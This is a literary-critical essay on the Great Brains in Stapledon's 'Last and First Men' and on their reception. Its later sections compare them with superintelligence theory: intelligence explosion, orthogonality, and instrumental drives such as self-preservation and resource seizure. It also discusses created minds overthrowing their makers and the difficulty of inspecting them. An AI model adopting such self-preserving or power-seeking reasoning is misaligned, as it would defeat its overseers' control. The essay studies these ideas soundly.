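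Mortality does not give the Fifth Men the modesty their makers wanted. In chapter XII, *The Last Terrestrials* in the Standard Ebooks edition, they discover how to make themselves immortal but decide against it, because they think it would be a spiritual disaster. Instead, they lengthen the lives of later generations to fifty thousand years. The narrator says that being long-lived but mortal gives their culture its chief brilliance. Even so, they believe they are near the peak of life's achievement. When they have to leave the Earth, they find the idea of redesigning humanity for another planet repugnant, partly because it would probably mean sacrificing their own harmonious constitution.

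### Trials and the first pair

The Great Brains experiment for some thousands of years, and most of their experiments only rule out a promising method. Disagreements over policy halt the project several times, though the narrator does not say what the policies were. The Great Brains go to war with each other once, using chemicals, microbes and armies of "human automata", presumably their controlled servants.

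This is the only war among the Great Brains that Stapledon mentions. They shared one ancestor and one ruling passion, and they had worked together on physics and astronomy for thousands of years. Perhaps they found it easier to agree about atoms because they could settle those disputes by measurement, but they couldn't measure how much anger or egoism a good person ought to have.

After long periods of neglect, the Great Brains produce two individuals very close to the plan. They are twins, male and female, grown in the laboratory from a single fertilised egg. Natural twins from one egg are almost always the same sex, so the Great Brains must have altered at least one of them. The narrator calls the twins the Adam and Eve of the new species.

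### Designing what the makers could not feel

The narrator compares the Great Brains to a blind race that invents organs of sight, and the comparison holds up to a point. Blind engineers could learn that light travels in straight lines and bounces off objects, work out that a lens would form an image, and connect a light-sensitive surface to a nerve. They could test the result by checking whether the creature avoided obstacles it had not touched. They could do all this without ever finding out what seeing was like. The Great Brains, who feel no tenderness themselves, can likewise check whether their creatures comfort one another or make sacrifices.

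The Great Brains' task is easier than the blind race's in one respect, because they have living examples to study, like blind engineers who keep sighted animals in the laboratory. They have watched captive Third Men for thousands of years, and the first Great Brain has reconstructed the history of every earlier human species. One of these, the Second Men, already had some of the inborn higher interests that the plan calls for.

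A copy of the Third Men would have inherited their love of cruelty, so the Great Brains had to decide which feelings to strengthen and which to restrain. This made the task harder, because engineers can judge an eye by its accuracy but have no such simple test for a character. The narrator reports that the Great Brains succeeded but says little about how they chose.

The Great Brains did not design the Fifth Men's faces, because faces seemed unimportant to them. The first pair's features developed through ordinary biological forces and had an expression never before seen on a human face. People who love one another would hardly have left the face out of the design. The omission did no harm, but only because the rest of the body plan supplied what the designers had missed.

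In this novel, a mind can apparently specify values it does not feel if it has good examples to study. The Great Brains had planned to attain perfect knowledge "vicariously", through the Fifth Men. Like blind engineers who had designed creatures that could see, they needed to trust reports they could not check, and they do not seem to have managed it.

### The second war

The narrator covers the end of the Great Brains in part of one long sentence. At first the Great Brains foster the Fifth Men earnestly. When the Fifth Men assert their independence, the Great Brains fail "piteously" to understand or sympathise with them, and try to tyrannise them. For a time the two communities, each intolerant of the other, divide the planet. In the war that follows, the Fifth Men exterminate the automata, and the Great Brains starve or are blown to pieces. The Fifth Men suffer terrible losses, civilisation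 collapses, and the survivors must rebuild it from its foundations.

The Great Brains' creation of the Fifth Men repeats much of what happened when the Third Men created the Great Brains. In both cases the makers raise their creation with great care, and it outgrows them. Each project divides its makers and leads to bloodshed before it succeeds. Both end in a war that destroys the makers, and in both wars hunger is a weapon against the Great Brains. Hunger nearly defeats them during the Third Men's revolt, until their controlled servants save them. In the war with the Fifth Men, some of the Great Brains starve, possibly because the Fifth Men have killed the servants who fed them.

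The roles differ, however. In the first war, the Third Men rebelled against the Great Brains they had created, who had ruled them for thousands of years. In the second, the Fifth Men rebelled against the tyranny of their own makers, the Great Brains. The Third Men had wanted a superior being to govern them and had expected to go on living under him, whereas the Great Brains set out to make their own replacements. Stapledon calls both the controlled servants and the Fifth Men "supplanters", but the old attendants discovered too late that they had been helping to produce theirs.

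It is strange, then, that the Great Brains and the Fifth Men fought. The narrator gives no cause beyond the Great Brains' failure to understand their successors, but their original reasoning suggests one. They gave the Fifth Men love, art and bodily pleasure because they thought a mind needed these things to know more, but the Fifth Men valued them for their own sake. A Great Brain who saw his successors spending centuries on friendship and sport could easily have concluded that they were neglecting their work and tried to make them return to it. Although he had agreed to be surpassed at research, he might never have agreed to let his successors decide how much it mattered.

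A later succession in the novel goes more smoothly. The Seventeenth Men, on Neptune, suffer from subtle flaws that their makers could not comprehend. They devote all their strength to producing an improved version of themselves, which replaces them after a few hundred thousand years, and the novel mentions no war. Stapledon describes the new type as "essentially like their own", so the Seventeenth Men could probably understand their successors.

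### Whether the wager paid off

No Great Brain lives to see the Fifth Men's mature culture, which flourishes for scores of millions of years. Its science is the best evidence that the diagnosis was right. The Great Brains had run out of new fields. The Fifth Men concentrate on one group of subjects for perhaps a hundred thousand years, until it seems exhausted, then turn to others, and find the first group far more fruitful when they return to it. New discoveries repeatedly overturn the foundations of their science until they establish "psychophysics", which states the basic ideas of psychology in physical terms and those of physics in psychological terms. They then find that the most fundamental relations in the physical universe are of the same kind as the fundamental principles of art.

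The Great Brains had no art, so they could hardly have made this discovery about the nature of things, which seems to need a mind that knows both physics and beauty. They had complained that their own knowledge was systematic but enigmatic. The Fifth Men's artists go further and treat their works as instruments for perceiving features of the cosmos that are too vast to grasp otherwise. As De Abaitua notes, though, the cosmos remains too complex for art to make it entirely known. The Fifth Men find no evidence that any mind will ever be able to appreciate the whole, and this horrifies them.

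It is also hard to tell how much of the Fifth Men's success comes from their feelings, because they have other advantages, any of which might explain a good deal of it. All ten thousand million of them are in telepathic contact, their brains are better organised, and machines do the drudgery. They also have thousands of times longer than the Great Brains, who had been at work for about six thousand years when their progress slowed.

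The Fifth Men's wider nature sometimes hinders their research. Their greatest discovery is that past events still exist in some sense and that a living mind can enter them. One of the first children to try it describes "little red people living in a squat white tower", the attendants of a Great Brain. The first hint of the discovery comes from biology, on purely empirical grounds. Many of the Fifth Men have learned to find transience beautiful, and they are so attached to this idea that they plan to destroy the researchers, but common sense prevails just in time.

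The Fifth Men also fail to explain why the moon has begun to approach the Earth. In chapter XV, *The Last Men* in the Standard Ebooks edition, the narrator reveals that their spiritual development had pulled the moon from its orbit. In the novel, then, scientists who ignore the inner life cannot predict orbits, which supports the Great Brains' view that they were missing something important. But the Fifth Men, whom they designed to supply what was missing, also fail to see the connection and lose their planet.

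The Great Brains had designed the Fifth Men to care for all minds, and the move to Venus tests this. Intelligent creatures live in the planet's ocean. The Fifth Men see a grave moral problem and try to negotiate, hoping to share Venus. But the oxygen they release is slowly burning the natives to death, and in the end the Fifth Men exterminate them. They had strongly condemned the Great Brains for murdering the Earth's animals out of "blind intellectualism", and they feel lasting guilt over their own killing, though some call it terrible but right. On Venus, the Martian units that the Great Brains had put into the Fifth Men's brains multiply out of control and cause a cancer of the nervous system. Disease and heat reduce the species to a few ignorant island tribes.

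Hundreds of millions of years later, the Sixteenth Men, a species much like the Fifth, are still baffled by the nature of time and by the mind's relation to the world, a problem the first Great Brain thought he had solved in passing. The Sixteenth Men have bodies, affections and no selfishness. They conclude that an individual brain in physical isolation can go no further, so they set out to join brains together.

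The Last Men, the eighteenth species, achieve this. Individually they resemble the Fifth Men, but groups of ninety-six can become a single mind, to which most of the old philosophical puzzles are no longer puzzling. On rare occasions the whole species becomes one mind and understands far more, but its members cannot clearly remember what they understood. Boyarkina says that the Last Men attain cosmic fulfilment, but the narrator, who is one of them, calls their achievement "a minute beginning" and does not know whether any mind will ever complete it.

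The narrator credits affection with part of the advance. The group mind depends on special organs in the brain, but he says it could not emerge without the extreme intimacy that sexual love creates among the members. He belongs to such a group himself, so he is hardly a neutral judge. If he is right, the Great Brains' first idea, that they needed more brains, was less foolish than it looked. The Last Men, who are fond of one another, number a million million, a hundred thousand times the ten million brains that the Great Brains had once planned.

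## The Great Brains in later fiction and criticism

Writers have responded to *Last and First Men* since the year after it appeared, but few mention the Great Brains. Churchill summarised the novel without mentioning them. C. S. Lewis may have had them in mind when he acknowledged a similarity to Stapledon, and Arthur C. Clarke discussed them briefly in old age. Most critics write about the novel as a whole. Resemblances in later fiction are weak evidence of influence, because disembodied brains were familiar before 1930.

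### Churchill's "Fifty Years Hence"

Winston Churchill's essay "Fifty Years Hence" appeared in The Strand magazine in December 1931, fourteen months after *Last and First Men*. Churchill describes a book he has just read, in which "fifteen or sixteen races of men" rise and fall over tens of millions of years, without naming it or its author. According to Langworth's *How Olaf Stapledon Inspired Churchill's Vision*, the literary scholar Paul Alkon identified the book as Stapledon's in 2006. Langworth searched the Churchill archives for letters between the two men and found none.

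Churchill says that "in the end" a race evolved that had mastered nature. Its citizens lived as long as they chose, had far wider pleasures and sympathies than ours, travelled between the planets, and could recall the past and foresee the future. This roughly fits the Last Men, who come at the end, can enter minds in the past and know how their world will finish. The Great Brains fit less well because, although they had mastered nature and could live indefinitely, they had no sympathies and could not leave their turrets. Churchill gives the wrong number of species, so he was probably writing from memory and may have blended several of them.

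Churchill's worry is nevertheless close to that of the Great Brains. He asks what good all this was to the superior race, and whether they knew any more than we do about why we are here and what life is for. The Great Brains similarly find that their knowledge explains nothing fundamental. Churchill then warns that science may destroy all that makes life "majestic and tolerable" unless "Mercy, Pity, Peace and Love", a phrase from William Blake, grow equally. He does not use the Great Brains as an example, though they would have been the obvious one.

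The race Churchill uses has wide sympathies, but he doubts that it could answer the old questions. The Great Brains were more hopeful, because they expected a more broadly based mind to attain full knowledge. Churchill looks to religion instead, and says that people have never had more need of "the hope of immortality and the disdain of earthly power".

The essay also discusses making people to order. Langworth quotes Larry Arnn, the president of Hillsdale College, who summarizes this as some people breeding others in laboratories and making them better or worse according to the jobs they want done. The Great Brains breed their controlled servants this way. But Churchill need not have taken the idea from Stapledon, because Haldane had predicted laboratory births in 1924, and Langworth also names Wells and the Czech writer Karel Čapek as influences on the essay.

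### Lewis's severed head

In C. S. Lewis's novel *That Hideous Strength*, published in August 1945, a sinister scientific institute is gaining control of England. At its headquarters it keeps alive the head of Alcasan, a scientist guillotined in France for poisoning his wife. The brain bulges from the opened top of the skull, and technicians pump air through the mouth to make the head speak.

*Two Different Prefaces to C.S. Lewis' "That Hideous Strength"*, by the Lewis scholar Brenton Dickieson, reprints in full the preface Lewis dated Christmas Eve 1943. In it, Lewis says he believes that "one of the central ideas of this tale" came to him from conversations with a scientific colleague, and that he only later met "a rather similar suggestion" in Stapledon's works. If he is mistaken, he says, Stapledon has ideas enough to lend, and he would not be ashamed to borrow, since he admires Stapledon's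 invention, though not his philosophy. Lewis left the whole passage out of the shorter preface he wrote for an abridged edition.

Lewis does not say what the idea was, which colleague suggested it or which of Stapledon's books he meant. The severed head is a strong candidate for the idea because it is central to the plot and resembles a Great Brain. It has outgrown its skull and needs machinery for its blood and its voice. A scientist might well have mentioned such a thing, since experimenters had kept a dog's brain alive by 1929.

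Filostrato, the institute's physiologist, also has ambitions similar to those of the Great Brains. He thinks organic life is no longer needed now that it has produced mind, and he regards the head as the first of a new kind of man. He wants to clear the Earth of trees and birds, much as the Great Brains exterminate every animal they consider useless.

But the "central idea" could be broader, such as a small group of scientists taking charge of human evolution. Stapledon returns to that subject in several places, and Lewis refers to his "works" in the plural. Lewis also says that the novel's serious point is the one he had tried to make in *The Abolition of Man* (1943), where he argues that man's power over nature turns out to be the power of some people over others. The head is one of many illustrations of that argument. It also looks less like a Great Brain than like Belyaev's Professor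 Dowell, another adult scientist whose head outlives his body. The idea was probably the head, or the new kind of man that Filostrato hopes to develop from it, but the preface does not settle the matter.

Even if Lewis meant the head, he claimed to have thought of it independently. According to Smilde's *Quotations and Allusions in C. S. Lewis, That Hideous Strength*, *Last and First Men* helped prompt Lewis to try writing science fiction, and his first attempt was *Out of the Silent Planet* (1938). If he met the similar suggestion in *Last and First Men*, the conversations with his colleague must have taken place before 1938. They were more than five years old by the time he wrote the preface, and he could easily have mixed up the order, as he admits.

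The Great Brains choose their own policies and nobody speaks through them, whereas Alcasan's head decides nothing. Filostrato believes that his apparatus has brought the dead man back and that Alcasan himself is speaking. The directors of the institute know that the head is a mouthpiece for invisible beings they call macrobes, who are really fallen angels.

In this respect the head is more like Stapledon's communicants, the supposed mediums, except that nobody in another world speaks through them, while an evil spirit does speak through the head. Lewis thus attributes the institute's cruelty to evil spirits and the people who agree to serve them, while Stapledon attributes the Great Brains' cruelty to what their makers left out of them.

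Smilde says that Lewis was repelled by the philosophy that seemed to go with this kind of fiction, but Lewis and Stapledon agreed on more than this suggests. In *The Abolition of Man*, Lewis defends the view that some things really deserve to be valued. He uses "men without chests" for people whose education has neglected the trained feelings that should connect intellect and appetite. The Great Brains eventually reach a similar conclusion about themselves.

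The Great Brains set out to design a better species, but C. S. Lewis thinks that a generation able to design its descendants would have a terrible power over them. He also fears that the designers would recognise no values to guide them. In Stapledon's novel the designers are in danger too, and both the Third Men and the Great Brains lose control of what they make and die.

### Clarke's screen-watchers and bodiless minds

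Clarke found *Last and First Men* in the public library at Minehead, Somerset, in 1931, when he was thirteen. Before he returned it, he wrote a detailed synopsis of the future history and copied out its five time scales. He tells the story in his 1995 review for Times Higher Education, where he says that no other book had a greater influence on his life.

In the same review he suggests that "today's couch potatoes", changing channels by remote control, may be the precursors of the Great Brains, Stapledon's "still more sedentary" beings, who sit in concrete igloos while their sense organs roam the world. He cites a statistic from *New Scientist* that 18 per cent of American women and 9 per cent of American men would rather give up sex for a week than their remote control, and says the Great Brains may be nearer than Stapledon imagined.

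Clarke is partly joking, and his comparison fits the Great Brains' immobility best. But a Great Brain's own sense organs cannot leave the turret, so his servants do the roaming. Unlike a television viewer, who wants entertainment, a Great Brain works obsessively and does not know how to relax. The Great Brains also didn't choose to give anything up for their research. Their builders had taken that choice away, and they became jealous of people who still had it.

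Clarke also reports a late remark by Stapledon that bears more directly on the Great Brains. Stapledon lectured to the British Interplanetary Society in October 1948, at Clarke's invitation. A member complained that it was hard to feel kinship with the strange human types Stapledon had invented for very large planets. Stapledon replied that he could accept any form of life, however alien, if it was "orientated to the fundamental values", which he thought must hold for all races at all times.

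By this test, the Great Brains fail because for most of their history they recognise only one of the things Stapledon considered worth having, not because of how they look. Lewis, by contrast, makes the head in his novel disgusting to look at, and wants readers to treat their disgust as a sign that something is morally wrong.

Clarke's own fiction includes minds even less embodied than the Great Brains. In *The City and the Stars* (1956), a galactic civilisation sets out to make a pure mentality, a mind with no body, because it believes that every natural creature's body and senses distort its picture of the universe. The first, the Mad Mind, is insane and does enormous damage before its makers can imprison it. The second, Vanamonde, is immensely powerful, friendly and childlike.

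In both Clarke's novel and Stapledon's, the makers want a mind that can understand the universe better than they can, and an early attempt ends in insanity. Clarke's civilisation concludes from its ignorance that a mind must lose its body to see truly, whereas the Great Brains conclude from theirs that they have too little body. Because Vanamonde succeeds, Clarke's novel is more favourable to bodiless intelligence than Stapledon's, although Vanamonde still has a great deal to learn from people.

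A critic in Reason's *Science Fiction in Perspective* argues that Clarke could not have written *The City and the Stars* without *Last and First Men* and *Star Maker*. Given what Clarke said about *Last and First Men*, a general debt is almost certain, but that does not establish a specific debt to the Great Brains, and the critic does not claim one. Authors are also not always reliable about their own influences. In the 1995 review, Clarke is startled to learn that the American critic Leslie Fiedler had described his *Childhood's End* (1953) as making explicit the mythological meanings of Stapledon's *Odd John*. He says he had no idea, and that few writers know what they are up to until the critics tell them.

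Claims of influence on films and games need at least as much caution. The brain in Curt Siodmak's novel *Donovan's Brain* (1942), which Hollywood has filmed several times, lives in a tank and controls a man's will from a distance, much as the Great Brains control their servants. The villain of the video game *Metroid* (1986), Mother Brain, is a huge brain in a glass case. Siodmak and the game's designers could have found brains and heads on life support in many other places, so neither resemblance proves a debt to Stapledon unless they acknowledge one.

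Boyarkina compares the Great Brains with the community in Lois Lowry's novel *The Giver* (1993), which suppresses emotion with pills, but doesn't claim that Stapledon influenced Lowry. Lowry's characters can recover the emotions their ancestors had, but a Great Brain can't because he never grew the tissue needed to feel them.

### Lem on the pace of invention

The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem discussed Stapledon at length in a book on science fiction and futurology, published in Kraków in 1970. Parts of the discussion appeared in English in 1986 as "On Stapledon's *Last and First Men*". According to the abstract in Science Fiction Studies' *Article Abstracts* (1986), Lem ranked Stapledon with Borges as a master of philosophical fantasy. He most admired Stapledon's idea of humanity as a unity of opposites, with so much potential that each civilisation can realise only part of it. The Great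 Brains are the most extreme case in the novel, since their makers chose which part to realise and removed the rest.

Lem objects mainly to the design of the whole history, but his objections can be tested on this episode. He thought Stapledon was wrong to reduce each civilisation to its "bare biological seed", so that only heredity connects one human species with the next. The Great Brains are a partial exception, because the Third Men teach the first one everything they know before he overtakes them. The objection applies better to the war with the Fifth Men, after which the survivors have to rebuild civilisation from nothing.

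Lem also thought that Stapledon ignored a law of technological growth. In passages that the science fiction writer Damien Broderick quotes in *Lem on the Singularity and Great Filter, in 1970* (1999), Lem argues that technology grows exponentially because new information comes from combining existing information. He says "long millennia" cannot separate the discovery of the chromosome's structure from the ability to direct a species' development. The Third Men take many thousands of years to learn to alter heredity, and several thousand more to grow a promising super-brain. The first gene-edited children were born in 2018, sixty-five years after scientists worked out the structure of DNA. Lem was right that Stapledon's timetable for genetics was much too slow, though nobody has tried to grow a brain the size of a house, which would be far harder.

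Lem's law, that knowledge breeds knowledge, is compatible with the argument of the episode, even though it seems to imply that ten thousand collaborating Great Brains should speed up and they instead slow down after three thousand years. Lem was writing about technology, and the Great Brains' technology continues to improve. After their progress in fundamental theory has slowed, they perfect the controlled servants and design the Fifth Men. They can't find a new kind of question, but Lem's law does not imply that they would.

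He suggests a literary reason for Stapledon's repeated catastrophes. Without them, he says, civilisation would have developed beyond "the capacities of any artist's imagination", and Stapledon could not have written the book. This may help explain why the Great Brains fail as they do. A novelist can describe a superior mind that gets stuck and envies its servants far more easily than the discoveries it would make if it kept succeeding.

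Lem also complains that Stapledon never shows a civilisation that must regulate technology worldwide to keep it under control. The Third Men come close, since their world government fails to stop a few of its own members from starting work on the super-brain.

### Detachment, cruelty and the telling of the story

The first books devoted to Stapledon appeared in 1982 and 1983. Philmus (1984), in *Undertaking Stapledon*, reviewed three of them and thought Patrick McCarthy's the best introduction. All three cover Stapledon's work in general, but some of their claims help interpret the Great Brains.

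McCarthy says the spiritual values in Stapledon's books come from people's awareness of themselves in relation to other selves and to the universe. The most developed attitude is "objective detachment from parochial or individual concerns". Philmus agrees that Stapledon used his books mainly to promote the values that come with detachment.

The Great Brains are an awkward case because Stapledon credits the first of them with "complete detachment", the quality he most wanted to encourage, yet their species commits mass murder. McCarthy's account suggests a difference between the two kinds of detachment. The kind he describes starts from "concrete experience of ourselves and others", and the Great Brains lack that starting point because they have never loved particular people whom they could learn to look beyond.

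Leslie Fiedler's *Olaf Stapledon: A Man Divided* (1983) is much more hostile. According to Philmus, Fiedler presents Stapledon as a sado-masochist and says that his response to "the repulsive and freakish seems to verge on the pathological". A reader could support this by pointing to the captives whose living brains the Great Brains spread out on a table, or to the crowds who enjoy the suffering of the first Great Brain's animals. Philmus rejects the charge as unbalanced and, at best, very doubtful. The torture of the captives takes up a single paragraph, with no individual victim and no scene, which suggests that Stapledon did not want to linger over pain.

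John Kinnaird, whose study of Stapledon also came out in 1983, finds the symbolism of the novels in "abstract configurations" more than in single figures. Whole species act as characters. This describes the episode well, since nobody in it has a name and only the first Great Brain has anything like a biography. Readers have to find the meaning in the pattern of events, above all in the two occasions when creations kill their makers.

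John Huntington argued that readers gave too much credit to Stapledon's ideas and too little to his narration. According to his abstract in Science Fiction Studies' *The Science Fiction of Olaf Stapledon* (1982), the ideas would be much less impressive without the narration. He took his terms from the French theorist Gérard Genette, who studied, among other things, how much space a narrative gives to a stretch of time. In the Great Brains' story these proportions are very uneven, so readers learn far more about the machinery than about anyone who dies. Stapledon describes the first brain's pump, fan and eyes one by one, but covers four hundred years of failed experiments in a sentence and the destruction of the whole species in part of another.

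In the same issue, Curtis C. Smith examined the novel's manuscript at Liverpool and found that Stapledon had carefully revised his diction and tone. This makes it more likely that the echoes in the episode, such as the repeated word "supplanters", are deliberate.

### Engineered humans and the 2026 revival

Recent critics have been more interested in the Great Brains as an example of people redesigning themselves. Sherryl Vint's list of deliberately engineered species, in *Science Fiction* (2021), begins with them and runs to the Ninth Men. It wrongly includes the Sixth Men, who evolve naturally from the remnants of the Fifth on Venus. But grouping the Great Brains with other engineered species is useful. The same methods produce the Fifth Men, so the Great Brains' failure cannot be a verdict on human engineering in general, whereas for Lewis it would be.

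Boyarkina gives the Great Brains a central place in the novel. Besides suggesting that they anticipate artificial intelligence, she reads them as a reply to utopian thinkers who value cognition above everything else in human beings. The text gives good support to her view that Stapledon measures them against his ideal of personality-in-community, in which individuals and their society develop together, and finds them far from it.

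It does not support everything she says about their character. She quotes the novel as calling them "too individualistic, egoistic and indifferent", but only the last sentence of her quotation, about caring no more for men and women "than for material in a test-tube", appears in the chapter, which HILOBROW reprinted as *Last and First Men (2)* (2026). The Great Brains are indifferent, but they are not egoistic, because they treat even themselves as instruments.

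The novel has become much easier to find since it entered the public domain in the United States in January 2026. HILOBROW published an excerpt in five instalments between 7 February and 6 March, as part of editor Josh Glenn's project to revive what he calls Radium Age science fiction, from about 1900 to 1935. The first two instalments cover the Great Brains from the earliest experiments to their decision to make a successor, with pictures the site labels "AI-assisted". The last, *Last and First Men (5)*, goes on to the culture of the Fifth Men. Project Gutenberg released the complete novel on 2 July.

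HILOBROW starts the story with the builders already at work in their remote corner of the planet, so its readers miss the previous chapter, including the debate over whether to build a super-brain at all.

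## How far the Great Brains anticipate superintelligent AI

In 2021 a member of the Science Fiction Book Club asked Stapledon's biographer, Robert Crossley, whether readers had more to learn from the novels. Crossley named artificial intelligence first. He said the Great Brains episode "seems to anticipate" its development and risks, then moved on to genetic engineering without explaining how.

In 2025, Boyarkina argued more fully that Stapledon came very close to the idea of AI. She reads the Great Brains as a metaphor for AI or for biocomputers, which compute with living cells. She finds them alike mainly in character, since the Great Brains reason without love or compassion. As a possible source, she points to a calculating machine that the Spanish engineer Torres demonstrated in Paris in 1920. It took arithmetic problems from a keyboard and printed the answers, and she believes Stapledon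 would have noticed such inventions.

Stapledon certainly knew that calculating machines existed, but he did not model the Great Brains on them. Chapter XI of the Standard Ebooks text mentions "mechanical calculators" once, as an example of something a Great Brain would not care about. The narrator's "intelligent machines" are the controlled servants, who have human bodies and brains. The Fifth Men later leave mining, transport and farming to self-regulating machinery, but the narrator does not suggest that it thinks. Stapledon imagined both automatic machinery and superhuman intellect, but he did not combine them in this episode. Biocomputers are a closer match than AI, because a Great Brain is living nerve tissue that depends on apparatus.

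Popular writers have made looser comparisons. According to PopMatters' *Olaf Stapledon*, the Great Brains take over by creating sleeper agents who pass for Third Men, in a paranoid war that prepared the way for *The Terminator* and *Blade Runner*. Nothing like this happens in the novel, where the controlled servants are an army that appears on the battlefield long after the Great Brains have come to power. The same article says H. G. Wells credited Stapledon with ideas in *The Time Machine*, which was published when Stapledon was about nine.

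Superhuman intellects appeared in fiction before the Great Brains. Critics generally consider J. D. Beresford's *The Hampdenshire Wonder* (1911) the first example, according to *Ted Chiang on Superintelligence and Its Discontents*. Crossley reports that Stapledon owned a copy and that it influenced his later novel *Odd John*. But Beresford's prodigy is born to ordinary parents, whereas the Third Men set out to build a superior mind, which is closer to what AI developers do.

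### Whether theorists of superintelligence cited the episode

The modern theory of superintelligence usually starts with the British statistician I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking. In a 1965 paper, Good predicted an "ultraintelligent machine". He remarked in that passage that people seldom make his point outside science fiction, but he named no novel. Barrat's account of the idea's origin, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, does not mention Stapledon. It traces the idea to Good's interest in artificial neural networks, computer models loosely based on brain cells. IBM had asked Good in 1960 to evaluate an early network, the Perceptron, and he gave the first talks on ultraintelligence two years later.

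The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge mentions Stapledon in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the essay that made "singularity" a common name for the moment when superhuman minds take over the course of events. He cites *Star Maker*, not *Last and First Men*, to illustrate how science fiction writers could once set such fantasies millions of years in the future but now expect them soon. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) lists Stapledon's works among the speculative writing that followed Haldane's *Daedalus*, without singling out a species or a book.

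Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*, a page on the book's website, recommends against anchoring on stories about AI. None of these writings shows that the Great Brains influenced the theory.

The best-documented connection between *Last and First Men* and the singularity is a criticism Lem made of the novel in 1970. He complained that Stapledon had ignored the exponential growth of technology, and added that such growth prevents anyone from seeing beyond the twenty-first century. Broderick thinks Lem reached Vinge's idea, and even his image of a horizon, more than a decade before Vinge did. If so, the novel prompted an early account of the singularity because Lem objected to what Stapledon had left out.

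### The intelligence explosion

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human being, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design one better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Vinge expected each round to take less time than the one before, because the designers would be more intelligent.

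The first Great Brain improves himself and his descendants, but the narrator mentions no further round of improvements. Even at sixty years to a generation, the six thousand years before the crisis over research leave time for a hundred generations, each designed by the last, so slow growth is only part of the explanation. For most of this period, the Great Brains study atoms and stars and do not think of their own minds as needing improvement.

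When they finally do, they fail. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom expresses the speed of such a process as a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. An explosion requires optimisation power to grow faster than recalcitrance. The Great Brains have ten thousand superhuman researchers and search for better brain tissue for some thousands of years without success, so recalcitrance must be enormous in their case. Good's argument does not rule this out, because he shows that an ultraintelligent machine could work on its own design but assumes that the work would keep producing improvements.

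Stapledon came closer to anticipating Vinge's distinction between "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours running much faster, and "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different quality. Vinge asks whether a dog's mind, run at high speed through a thousand years of dog life, would gain any human insight. He suggests that the result might be different if the mind were cleverly rewired first. The Great Brains reach the same conclusion about size. They realise that "mere bulk of brain" will not solve the deeper problems and look for a "new brain-quality". Vinge thinks that most speculation about superintelligence makes the mistake of imagining the weak kind. In Stapledon's novel, published sixty-three years earlier, the Great Brains make a similar mistake and then recognise it.

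### A fixed aim

Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. It concerns which minds are possible, not which ones people will build. The first Great Brain illustrates this well, because he understands the universe better than anyone before him and wants little except to understand it further.

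The Great Brains' beliefs about value change when they discover what is worth wanting, but their final goal stays the same. Someone who accepts the orthogonality thesis would expect this to be possible. The discovery could seem to count against the thesis because some philosophers hold that a sufficiently intelligent being would find out what is truly worth wanting and would then want it.

They also claim that only a mind with insight into values can attain full knowledge, which is harder to reconcile with the thesis. If they are right, intelligence and values are not independent at the highest level of intelligence, because a mind with nothing but curiosity could never reach it. However, Bostrom's wording allows for exceptions, and by intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. The Great Brains have plenty of that skill long before they have any insight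 into values, and it is enough for them to exterminate the Third Men. A superintelligence could therefore be extremely dangerous even if it would never understand the essential nature of things.

### What almost any aim requires

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that very different AI systems would tend to develop some of the same drives unless their designers counteracted them. Bostrom later called this instrumental convergence. A machine built to play chess and a machine built to cure a disease could both do more with extra computing power, and neither could do its job if it were switched off. Both would therefore have reason to seek resources and protect themselves, even though nobody had asked them to. The table compares Bostrom's list of such intermediate goals with the Great Brains' behaviour.

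| Intermediate goal | What the Great Brains do |
|---|---|
| Self-preservation | They avoid damage that would interrupt research |
| Keeping the final goal unchanged | They go on caring most for knowledge, but design successors who care about much else |
| Improving one's own mind | They enlarge themselves, add a sense of radiation and look for better brain tissue |
| Better technology | They develop new instruments, weapons and controlled servants |
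| Acquiring resources | They claim the whole planet for research and order the slaughter of useless animals |

Stapledon's treatment of self-preservation is especially close to the theory. The first Great Brain protects himself only so that he can go on with his research. This also explains why many Great Brains later give up their sanity, and some their lives, for research, since an agent that values its survival only as a means will sacrifice it when doing so serves its goal better.

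Yudkowsky pointed out in 2008 that an AI could destroy people without hating them, because it could have another use for the atoms in their bodies. The Great Brains likewise treat the Third Men as labour, experimental material or an obstacle.

Vinge hoped that a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one descended from animals that fought with "fang and talon". The Great Brains give reason to doubt this. Their makers removed anger and fear, yet they still kill more thoroughly than any predator because their research requires the planet. They are an imperfect test of Vinge's hope, though, because they are grown from human cells and are jealous of their servants by the time of the massacre. The narrator leaves open how much jealousy motivates the orders that start the war, so instrumental reasoning may explain only part of the killing.

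The Great Brains fit the second row of the table least well. An agent that wanted its goal to survive would try to give its successors the same goal. The Great Brains instead design the Fifth Men to love people, art and bodily life, and trust that knowledge will follow. They also ignore a rule that Vinge attributes to Good, that we should treat our inferiors as we would like our superiors to treat us. Vinge calls the rule a wonderful idea but finds it hard to say what the stronger party gains by following it. The Great Brains might have gained a good deal, since they were about to create their own superiors, whom they then tried to tyrannise.

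### Tissue, time and control

An AI system is software, so people can copy it along with everything it has learned. A Great Brain can grow a new individual from a cell of his body but cannot copy his mind, so each new Brain has to grow for decades and learn. The first Great Brain took at least a lifetime to raise ten thousand colleagues, whereas ten thousand copies of an AI system could be running as soon as people found enough computers. AI could therefore spread much faster than anything in the episode, which would give people less time to notice what was happening. The Third Men had thousands of years, although their short lives kept them from using the time well.

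Although the Great Brains are made of living tissue, they are hard to understand in much the same way as today's leading AI systems. Those systems are neural networks, which Good thought, "with their ultraparallel working", were as likely as ordinary programming to lead to an intelligent machine. Barrat calls such networks black boxes, because their builders can inspect the strength of every connection and every output, but nobody understands what happens in between. Similarly, the attendants of a Great Brain can walk about inside him and read the temperature and pressure of every part, but they can't learn from this what he is planning.

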